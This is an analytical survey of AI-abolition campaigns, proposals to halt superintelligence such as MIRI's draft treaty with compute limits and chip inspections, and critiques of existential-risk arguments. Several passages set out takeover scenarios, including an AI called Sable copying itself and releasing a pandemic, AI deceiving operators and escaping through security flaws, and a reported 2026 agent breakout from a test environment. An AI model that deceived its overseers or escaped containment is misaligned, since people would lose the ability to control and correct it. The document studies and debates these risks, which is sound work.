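Tacheva, Appedu and colleagues (2025) use the phrase "AI abolition" in *AI Abolition as Decolonial Rupture in AI Empire*. By "AI empire" they mean AI as a form of rule that continues colonialism, racism and patriarchy. They think critics focus too much on conspicuous cases such as predictive policing, and they find the same violence in hiring software, lending, healthcare scores and social media moderation. In their view, these systems both predict what people will do and make them easier to govern. They therefore argue that regulation, transparency and removing bias only "tinker at the edges".

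Abolitionists still want technology, but they want communities to control it, and they argue that people have been building such technology for decades. Their examples include Indigenous peoples' control of their own data, co-operatively owned platforms in Brazil, and Cybersyn, a computer network that Chile's socialist government built in the early 1970s to try to coordinate the economy. In the meantime, they say, people can refuse AI systems or feed them misleading information. Tacheva and colleagues claim a right to be "unreadable" to software that sorts people into categories.

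The examples show that other kinds of computing are possible, but they don't show how a bank would choose whom to lend to, or a hospital whom to treat first, after AI empire was abolished. Some also fit the argument badly. A project led by women engineers in 1980s Bulgaria to automate a greenhouse for spacecraft is a strange example of technology "from below", because it belonged to the space programme of a one-party state. It is also hard to know what would count as success, since Tacheva and colleagues say abolition is already happening and always has been.

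### What abolitionists ask for

Most of the demands are for people or institutions to refuse AI, for example by institutions declining to buy or use it. According to Waging Nonviolence, 68 US cities have rejected or cancelled contracts with Flock Safety, whose cameras record every passing number plate and let police search the records nationwide. A New York group, NYers for an AI Moratorium, wants a complete halt to AI use in classrooms.

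Governments can ban particular uses of AI. Santa Cruz, California, banned predictive policing in 2020. More than 20 US cities and states have banned or restricted police use of face recognition, although some had reversed their decisions by 2023 (Prospect, *Want to stop harmful tech?*).

Workers and communities can demand a veto over AI. McQuillan's councils are the most ambitious version of this demand. The Hollywood writers won something more modest, a contract that gives them some control over how AI is used in their work.

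Abolitionists also oppose data centres, sometimes by proposing a legal moratorium. Waging Nonviolence counts at least 142 groups in 24 US states organising against them. Many of these groups complain about local pollution or water use, which a company can answer by building somewhere else. *The earthly limits of data centre resistance* (Tsui and Martin, 2026) describes efforts by SpaceX, Blue Origin and Google to put data centres in space, where nobody would live nearby. McQuillan's objection would still apply there because he objects to the scale of the computing. HOLO's *Dan McQuillan Considers the (Terrible) Ecology of AI* (2024) quotes him calling decomputing "a logic for resisting datacentres" and a way of extending those struggles.

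Some people on the left who call themselves anti-AI don't want to get rid of it. In *Anti-AI Manifesto*, a letter to the socialist magazine *Cosmonaut* about a longer manifesto, Levi (2026) argues that a movement against the AI industry must also be a movement against capitalism. Levi tells readers to join a democratic socialist party, organise workers and accept that violence is necessary to establish democracy and to fight the most brutal reaction. But Levi sees capitalism, not AI, as the problem, and thinks that AI could one day abolish labour under socialism. McQuillan, by contrast, denies that AI is simply a tool that people can use for good or bad ends.

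### Non-reformist reform and Project Maven

Abolitionists can't end a large system at once, so they need a way to choose between smaller changes. In the 1960s, the philosopher André Gorz offered one by distinguishing reformist from non-reformist reforms. Reformist reforms are limited to what the existing system can absorb, while non-reformist reforms take power or resources away from the system and leave people better placed to demand more. Prison abolitionists adopted the idea. Sharlyn Grace, an Illinois lawyer and organiser quoted in Prospect, says abolition requires people to "shrink the system now", even while they lack the power to end it.

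More accurate face recognition fails this test if it helps police use the technology more widely. A ban on police use passes, as long as police don't get the same results from another supplier or under another name.

Project Maven shows how hard that condition is to meet. Maven was a US Department of Defense programme to automate the analysis of drone video, and in 2018 more than 4,000 Google employees protested against the company's part in it. That June, Google announced that it would not renew its contract when it ran out in 2019. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) records that Google then published principles that prohibited designing AI for weapons.

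Maven continued after the protest ended Google's involvement. The Pentagon now uses a targeting system of that name developed by Palantir, a data-analysis company. According to Waging Nonviolence, the system draws on 179 sources to build lists of people and infrastructure to target. In February 2025, Google removed the promise about weapons from its principles.

The campaign failed Grace's test, because the system grew even though one supplier left. It did better on the other part of Gorz's idea, whether people gain the power to demand more. Microsoft employees challenged an army contract in 2019, and Google and Amazon workers later organised against their employers' contracts with the Israeli military. But customers can adapt too, and *Push and Pushback* describes another contract whose terms prevent the companies from halting services because of a boycott.

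### Why extinction plays little part

None of this depends on whether AI could wipe out humanity. NarxCare and Flock's cameras would keep running under a ban on superintelligence, and a company trying to build superintelligence could work just as fast if predictive policing were banned.

Many of these writers go further and treat talk of extinction as a distraction. Tacheva and colleagues dismiss "AI safety" and "AI risk" as narrow interventions that deflect attention. Levi calls objections based on theoretical doomsdays meaningless. The *Radical Philosophy* essay argues that while people worried about a future catastrophe, companies spread ordinary AI undisturbed, at least for a while. Even if talk of extinction does deflect attention, that doesn't show that the risk is small.

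The case for abolition doesn't depend on AI being useless either. McQuillan, who calls generative AI "crap", thinks its makers greatly exaggerate what it can do, as does Bender, who defends resistance on similar grounds. Levi thinks it is pointless to deny what AI can do or soon will do. They can disagree about this because abolitionists would oppose a surveillance system even if it worked well.

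### Harm reduction and useful applications

When scrupulous people refuse a job, less scrupulous people may do it instead. Prospect gives an example from architecture. In 2020 the American Institute of Architects banned its members from designing spaces for executions or prolonged solitary confinement, after a campaign that Raphael Sperry launched in 2003. Opponents of the ban argued that America would keep imprisoning people and that good architects could make the prisons less cruel. Sperry and his colleagues replied that the quality of a prison's design is secondary when the people inside are unjustly imprisoned.

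Chelsea Barabas, then a doctoral student at MIT, faced a similar choice in AI. She was working with a team that hoped to improve the software that recommends whether to release defendants before trial. Community organisers persuaded her that the work would help perpetuate a larger injustice. The team modelled the judges instead, and built a tool that estimated the risk that a judge would unlawfully deprive someone of liberty.

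This is better than walking away, because an institution can often replace people who leave, as the Pentagon replaced Google. But it doesn't help a defendant whose judge still consults the old score. Waging Nonviolence avoids the dilemma by supporting both regulation of AI companions as a near-term safeguard and organising to convince the public that they shouldn't exist at all.

Abolition would also take away some things people value. The *Radical Philosophy* essay describes VFRAME, a project that trains software to find cluster munitions in video from conflict zones such as Syria. Human rights researchers couldn't find or pay enough experts to watch thousands of hours of footage, and watching it can be traumatic. Real images of the weapons are rare, so the team makes 3D models of the munitions and trains the software on simulated scenes. The essay presents this as evidence that "another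 AI" is possible.

Earl and Tacheva and colleagues can easily accept VFRAME, because they want to rebuild technology. McQuillan has more difficulty. When Hendrix said that AI helps scientists work out how proteins fold, McQuillan answered that his critique applied to that as well. Yet one of his main complaints is that nobody can say exactly why a neural network picked out a particular person as risky, which conflicts with due process, and that complaint doesn't apply to protein folding. His complaint about energy and scale might still apply, but somebody would have to weigh it against the medical benefits, and it has little force against a small project like VFRAME. Schneider adds that many people who use chatbots for play or invention won't recognise their own experience in McQuillan's account.

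### The objection that "AI" is not one thing

Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, share much of the abolitionists' politics but think that protest against "AI" can help the companies. The word covers methods, products, data centres and machines that don't exist yet. They argue that people who attack all of these together make AI sound like a single agent with a will of its own. That helps the companies because a frightening technology seems powerful and therefore worth investing in, and because people may blame "AI" for managers' decisions.

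Luccioni and LaCroix give an example of how companies benefit from the vagueness. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the AI chip maker Nvidia, has said that the world will use a lot more fossil fuel over the next few years, but that anyone who wants a sustainable future should "lean into AI". They point out that the models most useful for climate research are mostly small, whereas large language models are driving the construction of data centres.

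They would rather apply existing laws on negligence, copyright, competition and consumer protection, and add new laws aimed at particular uses. They cite a British law on models that generate child sexual abuse material. Because the technology changes quickly, they suggest reviewing these laws regularly, as governments did with the 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer.

Luccioni and LaCroix have a good point about slogans, but it is a weaker objection to the abolitionists' actual demands. Luccioni and LaCroix describe data-centre moratoriums, strikes and copyright lawsuits as direct responses to material harm. They also don't show that protest has made any company richer. According to Waging Nonviolence, local campaigns that stopped or delayed data centres cost technology companies $156 billion in 2025. Even if that figure includes the full value of projects that were only delayed, it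 is hard to see how the campaigns helped the companies.

McQuillan had already defined AI in his interview with Hendrix as systems built on neural networks, from deep learning onwards, and used "apparatus" for the institutions and ideas around them. This definition is clearer than a slogan, but it includes protein-folding software and excludes some of his own targets, such as the policing system PredPol, which he traces to models of human foraging and which didn't use deep learning. A ban on predictive policing avoids this problem because it applies whatever software the police use.

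## 2023 to 2025: the demand to halt AI because it could end humanity

Unlike a city's ban on predictive policing, a ban on superintelligence would have to hold in every country, because a machine able to kill everyone would be just as dangerous wherever somebody built it. The campaign for such a ban began by asking only that a few laboratories stop training bigger models for six months.

### From a six-month pause to a lasting ban

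The Future of Life Institute asked AI laboratories for a six-month pause in its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Kahn (2023), writing in *Fortune* on 29 March, counted more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two smaller AI companies. If the laboratories didn't agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

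The pause would have stopped little AI work. The institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that companies could keep selling existing systems and doing most kinds of research, since only a handful of them could train anything larger than GPT-4. It also admitted that the rules it wanted would take longer than six months to arrange, but it hoped the pause would give rival companies time to talk and build political support for those rules.

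The institute cited as a precedent the biologists who had halted experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different sources) and then agreed on rules at a conference at Asilomar, California, in 1975. But unlike the biologists, the AI laboratories were in a commercial race, which was the letter's main complaint, and none of the leading ones paused.

Yudkowsky didn't sign the letter. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an article for *Time*, he wrote that a six-month pause would be better than nothing but that the letter understated the danger (Yudkowsky, 2023). He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to all large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He also wanted a limit on the computing power anyone could use for training, which would be lowered as training became more efficient. He argued that engineers normally learn from their failures,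 but nobody would be left to learn from this one, so the first critical attempt had to succeed.

To enforce the halt, Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted governments to be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, he wrote that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs. A nuclear war would probably leave survivors, whereas he expected a superintelligence to kill everyone. Risking nuclear war makes sense if he is right about the danger, but if he is wrong, governments would be endangering millions of people to prevent training runs that would not have wiped out humanity.

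Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in 2023 to lobby and demonstrate for an international treaty. Stop AI, an American group that began in 2024, wants a permanent ban and has blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices. Its reasons include mass unemployment as well as extinction. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (November 2023) was one of the few early attempts to draft a treaty instead of only asking for one.

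In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A month later the Future of Life Institute launched its Statement on Superintelligence. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists signatories who agree on little else, including Steve Bannon, Susan Rice, a papal adviser on AI, and Prince Harry. These are the kind of "surprising validators" that Bristow and colleagues thought the AI debate might lose.

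| Demand | What would stop | For how long | What would end the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | The passing of time |
| Yudkowsky in *Time*, March 2023 | All large training runs | Indefinitely | No stated condition |
| PauseAI, from 2023 | Training of the most powerful general AI systems | Until two conditions hold | Knowledge of how to build them safely, and democratic control |
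| Stop AI, from 2024 | Development of AI smarter than humans | Permanently | Nothing |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, September 2025 | All AI research and development that could lead to superintelligence | No fixed term | By implication, far better techniques and understanding |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Until two conditions hold | Broad scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public support |

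Despite its name, PauseAI wants a moratorium. The Statement's signatories want one too, but they disagree about what to call it. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, says that experts want to "ban" superintelligence. Stuart Russell, another signatory, says in Hardin's press release that the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. But if nobody can yet meet that requirement, companies would still have to stop.

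The Statement demands public support as well as safety, so even if scientists proved superintelligence safe, the prohibition would remain until the public agreed to it. This makes the Statement easier to sign for people who worry more about jobs or human dignity than about extinction. However, the Statement doesn't specify how to measure scientific consensus or public support, or which training runs a government should stop in the meantime.

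### The argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares think that the default outcome of building superhuman AI with anything like current techniques and understanding is that people lose control of it. They are extremely confident of this. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments act aggressively and soon. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, reports that Yudkowsky once told a *New York Times* columnist that he had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI.

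Yudkowsky and Soares begin with the premise that somebody will eventually be able to build a superintelligence. Companies are trying to, they have a strong profit motive, and they may soon use AI to speed up their own research. No law of physics makes silicon inferior to brains. Yudkowsky and Soares decline to predict a date. The Argument's review, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, agrees with about half of their book but doubts this premise. It predicts that the current projects will produce AI that is superintelligent in some respects but not in general. That outcome wouldn't refute the book, which is about what happens *if* anyone succeeds.

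Their case also depends on the superintelligence pursuing goals, though not on its having feelings. A chess program defends its queen and sets traps as though it wanted to win, because training rewarded whatever led to winning. They expect training for success at harder tasks to produce the same goal-directed behavior. The Argument's reviewer thinks most of the intelligent disagreement is about whether it will. One objection is that companies could perhaps build something like a much better chatbot, which could help cure cancer without having any long-term plans. But the reviewer concedes that companies also want AI employees that can act independently. The objection is therefore a good reason to think a safer design is possible, but not that companies will choose it.

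The next premise is that engineers can't choose what those goals will be. Yudkowsky and Soares say that AI is "grown, not crafted", because engineers adjust billions of numbers until the system performs well, but nobody can tell from those numbers what goals it has. They compare this to evolution, which selected humans for survival and reproduction but left us craving ice cream and Doritos. Training an AI to be helpful might similarly give it strange goals that show up only in new circumstances. Kraus replies that no engineer supervised evolution, whereas AI developers can pause training, test the system and make changes, and have customers and laws to satisfy. The reviewer at The Argument was uncertain about this premise before reading the book and remained uncertain afterwards.

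Yudkowsky and Soares next rely on Bostrom's idea of instrumental convergence, with darker examples. A superintelligence might want the oxygen for something else, heat the planet with its machinery, or get rid of humans so that they couldn't build a rival AI. This step is only as strong as the premises about goals.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humanity would lose a fight with a superintelligence, and compare it to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. They illustrate this with a story about an AI called Sable that steals a copy of itself, gets access to biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. The Argument's reviewer accepts their premise and compares human plans to contain a superintelligence to five-year-olds plotting to steal cookies. Kraus doesn't accept it, because he thinks intelligence is not the same as power. He notes that Sable succeeds partly because its makers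 do no real safety testing and nobody suspects an AI of causing the plague. Better security at AI companies and laboratories would make each step harder, and billions of other AI agents might be around to resist Sable.

Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects instead that the book builds its conclusion into its definition of intelligence. MIRI's draft treaty does something similar by defining a superintelligence as an AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. That may be a sensible definition for a treaty, but in an argument it makes the premise that a superintelligence would defeat humanity true by definition. The dispute then moves to whether anyone could build such a machine, and the definition doesn't settle whether the machine would want to destroy us.

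The premise most relevant to a halt is that people won't be able to learn from their mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares think that methods that work on an AI too weak to kill us will fail on the first one that can, much as tests on Earth can't guarantee that a spacecraft will work near Mars. They also reject using AI to solve the problem, because they think an AI clever enough to help would already be too dangerous to trust.

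Kraus objects that they never explain why there should be such a clean break between safe and dangerous systems. If AI improves gradually, each generation could help make the next one safer. A commenter on MIRI's *The Problem* guessed that three years of work on near-human AI, before it became obviously superintelligent, would make a takeover about a third as likely. The disagreement is about whether AI will improve in sudden leaps, a question Russell also left open when he discussed the off switch.

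Yudkowsky and Soares think we have already seen enough warnings and shouldn't wait for more. By their reasoning, a plane with an even chance of crashing should be grounded before anyone calls the engineers. The Argument's reviewer doesn't think they prove this. In the reviewer's view, waiting is unacceptable only if a laboratory might stumble into superintelligence overnight, and the claim that this could happen is the weakest part of the book.

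Several of the book's premises are open questions, so it doesn't justify a figure like 99.5%. But its critics don't conclude that companies should carry on. Kraus thinks even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high, and The Argument's reviewer calls the companies' behaviour a gamble that no democratic society should allow. A person can reject half the premises and still want a halt, provided it would work.

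### How an international halt would work

MIRI's Technical Governance Team turned the demand into a draft treaty. According to MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, members of both houses of Congress had asked which laws would help. Bills followed in 2026. MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* warns that its authors are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published a full version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, with fifteen articles and a commentary on each.

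The United States and China would lead the agreement, because they have most of the leading developers and neither can succeed alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both stopped but everyone else continued, someone would probably catch up in a couple of years.

The draft prohibits any training run that uses more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP of computation, a hundredth of the figure in Biden's 2023 order. A developer planning a run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP must report it in advance, use only approved techniques, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs need no permission. People could keep using existing models but couldn't train them further with more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. The agreement's technical body could make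 exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps the same three thresholds.

These limits are strict. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models already exceeded the prohibited level of computation, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had used about three times that level for its V3 model. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and they call their figures guesses.

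Governments would enforce the limits by controlling chips. Within 120 days, each country would have to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, move it into a declared facility, and register it. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect hardly any individuals. Under favourable assumptions, 16 H100s running at full capacity would take about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. Countries would update the register every 90 days, give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and allow monitors to track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

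Inspectors would then check that companies weren't using the chips to train large new models, though companies could still run existing ones for their customers. Inspectors could use cameras, measure electricity consumption, and rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results matched. They could also connect the chips with slow cables, since training currently needs much faster connections than running a finished model. If inspectors couldn't verify what a facility was doing, its owner would have to switch the chips off. A country suspected of cheating would have 24 hours to admit inspectors to a site, up to 20 times a year.

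The most controversial part is the limit on research. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that limits on computation would soon stop working without such restrictions. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, after a little over four years, a training run at the monitored level of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP could achieve what a run at the prohibited level could at the start. Eventually, ordinary home computers might be enough. The draft therefore restricts research on more efficient training of general-purpose AI, on training spread across many small sites, and on better AI chips. Governments would interview researchers, track where they worked, and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the top AI companies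 have only about 5,000 technical staff.

Members could not sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to countries that refused to join. If such a country tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and visa bans or go to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or attack its data centres. Members would agree in advance not to treat such an attack as aggression if it was necessary, proportionate and aimed only at preventing superintelligence. To leave, a member would have to give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters.

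The agreement adds procedures to the airstrike Yudkowsky proposed. These procedures have an obvious gap, because the countries most likely to be attacked never signed the agreement and have promised nothing about how they will respond. If one of them has nuclear weapons, the agreement doesn't make attacking it any safer.

The halt would have no fixed end, and Scher and colleagues expect it might last for decades. They suggest governments could lift it once researchers had a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (making an AI's goals match what people want) and agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence. Lifting it would also require strong controls on misuse and a single, internationally monitored project to continue the work. The United States and China would both have to agree to relax the rules, so either could prolong the halt by refusing, although the other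 could still withdraw.

### When a halt is worth its cost

A halt would delay whatever good advanced AI could do. If AI would have cured a disease in 2035, people would die of it during the delay. Scher and colleagues write that leaders should weigh the risks and benefits of pauses of different lengths, but they give no formula. The following calculation uses invented numbers for illustration.

Suppose we measure everything in years of AI's benefits. A halt of T years costs T. A catastrophe would cost the equivalent of N years. If the halt lowers the chance of catastrophe from p to q, it saves (p − q) × N years on average, so it is worth having when

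(p − q) × N > T, which is the same as p − q > T/N.

If a halt lasts 10 years and a catastrophe would mean losing 100, the halt is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than 10 percentage points. If the catastrophe would mean losing 1,000 years, the halt breaks even at 1 percentage point.

The result depends on how much risk the halt removes as well as how much there is. With a ten-year halt and N = 100, if the risk is 50% and countries cheat so much that the halt only lowers it to 45%, the halt saves five years on average but loses ten, so it isn't worth having even though the danger is enormous. If the risk is only 15% but a well-enforced halt lowers it to 2%, the halt saves thirteen years on average, more than the ten it loses, and is worth having.

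A halt still can't remove more risk than exists, so someone who puts the risk at 1% can't justify a ten-year halt at N = 100, however well it works. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to motivate the agreement they propose. At N = 100, a ten-year halt that removed the entire 10% would only break even. At N = 1,000, it would have to remove just over a tenth of the risk.

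Many people would put N far above 1,000 for extinction, because it would also prevent every future generation. T/N then shrinks towards zero, and almost any halt that lowers the risk is worth having. But by the same arithmetic, a halt is disastrous if it raises the risk slightly, for example by starting a war or by pushing research into secret military projects with poor safety. A very large N therefore makes it essential to know whether a halt would lower or raise the risk. It doesn't settle the argument in favour of a halt, as Yampolskiy's infinite value of the universe was supposed to do.

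The calculation probably overstates what people would lose under MIRI's halt, since they would keep the AI they already have and miss only the improvements. Governments could also decide each year whether to extend the halt. Each extra year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than a further 1/N, or one percentage point at N = 100. The first few years might easily do that if they gave researchers time for work that companies are now rushing, but the thirtieth might not.

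### Secret projects and concentrated power

Scher and colleagues argue that a country that signed the agreement would struggle to train a superintelligence in secret, because the largest data centres are hard to hide. Intelligence agencies could easily find one with 100,000 advanced chips, and probably one with 10,000, because of its size and electricity use. The supply of chips is also easy to monitor, since the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced ones and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to print them. The draft agreement offers whistleblowers protection and asylum, so anyone running a secret project would have to trust every member of staff.

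They are less confident about small projects. They don't know whether agencies could find a cluster of 1,000 chips, and they expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. A few researchers with ordinary hardware could also work on a new kind of AI without attracting attention. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) acknowledges that harmless AI activities are hard to tell from dangerous ones. In August 2025 the team thought existing models couldn't speed up the creation of superintelligence very much. Once models could, inspectors would have to monitor how people used them as well as what people trained, and monitoring use is harder and more intrusive.

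The reply is therefore good only while powerful AI needs huge data centres. Persuasion's *Time for a Global Moratorium on Superintelligence* argues for acting quickly because better algorithms and chips could make monitoring impossible within a few years. That is a fair argument for starting early, but it also suggests that a halt lasting decades would depend more and more on the ban on research, the part governments would find hardest to check.

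Another weakness of the draft is that the United States and China could each veto a surprise inspection of itself, because such inspections need the approval of every member of the Executive Council, which at first consists of those two countries. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by encouraging both countries to run their own intelligence operations, and either could leave the agreement if it suspected the other. But the formal inspection process would work best against small countries, and the two countries that can most easily build a superintelligence would still have to spy on each other.

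One objection to a halt is that it would concentrate power. Two governments would decide which AI the rest of the world could build, and their officials would track chips and question scientists. Scher and colleagues admit that an authoritarian government could abuse these powers. They reply that the present course is worse, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of the world's most powerful technology. They also propose safeguards, such as narrow legal powers, transparency and shared control between countries.

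The comparison is reasonable, but it fits awkwardly with the rest of their case. They don't think anyone can currently build a superintelligence that obeys its owners, and if they are right, those ten people would have no more power than anyone else. The reply is more useful for persuading someone who thinks alignment will be easy, because that person has little reason to fear extinction but good reason to ask who will own the superintelligence.

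### What happens when the halt ends

A halt might only postpone the danger. Companies could save up money, ideas and chips while they waited, then make years of progress in a few months once the halt was lifted. That would leave the world little chance to learn from small failures.

In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred imagine a version of this problem in which a government bans companies from deploying AI but can't prevent research. Investors keep funding the research and lobby against the ban, and the new systems become more tempting to use as they improve. When the ban ends, companies release them all at once, without gradual testing in the real world, and unemployment rises much faster than it would have without the ban.

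MIRI's draft is better designed than that because it restricts research as well as training. It prohibits work on better AI chips and allows the Council to limit chip production so that nobody can stockpile large numbers of them. If the halt ended as Scher and colleagues suggest, development would resume under one monitored project instead of a race. But all of this depends on an orderly ending. If the agreement collapsed because a major country left or the public lost patience, other governments would have strong reasons to rush, and their researchers could quickly resume the prohibited work.

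Sterri and Skjelbred therefore emphasize public support. They argue that a ban needs enough support for governments to adopt it and keep enforcing it for years, and that people are unlikely to provide this unless they can see AI doing harm. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne propose using AI accidents as warnings. Sterri and Skjelbred object that letting accidents happen for the sake of a campaign is ethically doubtful. They add that the accidents might never come, since a dangerous AI could behave well until it was too powerful to stop, and that companies could dismiss smaller accidents as technical faults.

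Their own suggestion is to rely on unemployment. If AI quickly puts large numbers of people out of work, labour movements in many countries might demand a freeze on AI, which would also protect against extinction. They even suggest that campaigners might temporarily support faster automation and oppose measures that reduce the harm to workers, so that workers become angry enough to act.

This part of the plan is hard to defend. Sterri and Skjelbred admit that mass unemployment could strengthen authoritarian movements, increase international tension and make an agreement less likely. They also admit that the plan might fail if people found out about it, and workers would probably not forgive campaigners who had helped put them out of work. A movement to protect jobs might even stop the alignment research that would make it safe to end the ban.

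A treaty to halt AI would require governments to pay for inspections, give up new products and perhaps threaten war, all to prevent something nobody would see if the treaty succeeded. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist yet. They think leaders would find it if they understood the danger, and they propose starting with smaller steps, such as tracking chips and setting up emergency hotlines between Washington and Beijing. Those steps would be worth taking even if a full halt never came, because they would make a short pause easier to enforce, and society would lose far less than ten years of progress if the fears turn out to be wrong.

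## 2023 to 2026: the case that catastrophic risk is speculation or a distraction

A treaty to halt AI is justified only if the danger is real. Many people who oppose such a treaty think the danger isn't real or that other dangers matter more. Their opponents often call all of them deniers, although they want very different things from governments. Accelerationists such as Marc Andreessen want companies to build AI quickly under few rules. Critics of AI's present harms want strict rules now. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor want society to better withstand accidents and attacks, and they oppose attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands.

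### Andreessen's charges of speculation and contradiction

Andreessen called the fear of AI a moral panic in his 2023 essay. He gave more philosophical reasons on the podcast of Lex Fridman, who interviews scientists and technology executives at length. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down what Andreessen and other guests said into premises and conclusions. In their reconstruction, Andreessen makes two charges:

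- The arguments for existential risk make no testable predictions, so no evidence could prove them false. That makes them religious speculation instead of science, and extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof.
- The arguments contradict themselves. They imagine an AI capable enough to destroy the world, yet so limited that a bug or a blindly followed rule sends it off course.

The first charge is partly right. The only way to test whether a superintelligence would kill everyone is to build one, and Yudkowsky and Soares make their forecast harder to refute by declining to give a date. Watching how AI behaves can't refute the forecast either, because bad behaviour fits it and a deceptive AI would also behave well at first.

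But people can test some of the theory's steps. On the same podcast, Yudkowsky said that the critical moment comes when an AI can deceive its operators or get past their security. He pointed out that companies train AI on computers connected to the internet. He expected a sufficiently intelligent AI to escape through a security flaw instead of asking a human to copy it, because asking is slow and might raise the alarm. His account would look weaker if AI had become much more capable and never broken out of a test environment. OpenAI's agents did break out of one in July 2026, so that step is no longer speculation, even though some people took the incident for a marketing stunt. The later steps, in which an escaped AI secretly improves itself until it can kill everyone, remain untested.

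Andreessen's optimism has the same problem. No experiment can currently show that a superintelligence would be safe, so if we reject every claim about machines that don't exist yet, we have to reject his forecasts too.

His demand for extraordinary proof is a sensible rule for deciding what to believe, but a poor one for deciding what to guard against. People insure their houses without extraordinary proof that there will be a fire. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper about how the public debate handles risk, discusses other critics who dismissed the danger in 2023, including some in the *Washington Post* who also compared the warnings to religion. Its title refers to a basic principle of risk management: the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it.

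The charge of contradiction is weaker. Bostrom's paperclip machine might understand perfectly what its makers wanted and make paperclips anyway, because that is its goal. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon made a more careful version of the charge in 2022. They argued that the case for existential risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. To escape human control, a machine needs general intelligence, which would include the ability to think about its own goals. But the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal is only about skill at achieving goals. Their objection works only if a machine that can question its goals is likely to give them up, and people who think hard about their desires often keep them.

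Koçak and colleagues trace the dispute between Andreessen and Yudkowsky to two disagreements: whether the arguments for catastrophic risk have testable content, and whether the story of an AI escaping makes sense. Yudkowsky has the stronger argument about escape, while each is right about the testability of a different part of the theory.

Even if both of Andreessen's charges were right, they would remove only one reason for regulating AI, and his proposals go much further. He wants companies to build AI as fast and aggressively as they can, and open-source AI to spread freely. He would rely largely on existing laws to deal with people who use AI to commit crimes. Even if superintelligence is a fantasy, those laws could still be inadequate for wrongful arrests after faulty face recognition, or for patients who can't get painkillers because of a score.

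### The distraction argument

Critics of AI's present harms also distrust the extinction warnings, but their political aim is the opposite. Timnit Gebru, the AI researcher who founded DAIR, regards the warnings as a diversion by people who have invested heavily in AI companies. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wanted attention on known problems such as misinformation, biased results and the loss of privacy. A 2023 *Nature* editorial argued that talk of doomsday encourages countries to race each other, helps technology companies attract investment and resist regulation, and lets a small group of executives dominate the discussion.

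Andreessen shares some of this suspicion. His essay compares certain AI executives to the bootleggers who supported Prohibition because it got rid of their legal competitors. He concludes that governments should leave AI alone, whereas the critics of present harms want governments to regulate what the companies are already doing.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the distraction argument and examines it premise by premise. According to the argument, talk of existential risk has four effects that together distract society from present harms.

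The first supposed effect of extinction talk is more hype and investment. Funding for generative AI did rise nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, while people were talking about extinction. But ChatGPT had just come out, and its release probably caused both the investment and the fear.

Another argument is that AI executives dominate the debate and use their position to ask for self-regulation. Executives signed a prominent 2023 statement on extinction risk, but so did academics, politicians and others with no AI products to sell. Tobacco and energy executives also influenced policy, but they usually played down the dangers of their products.

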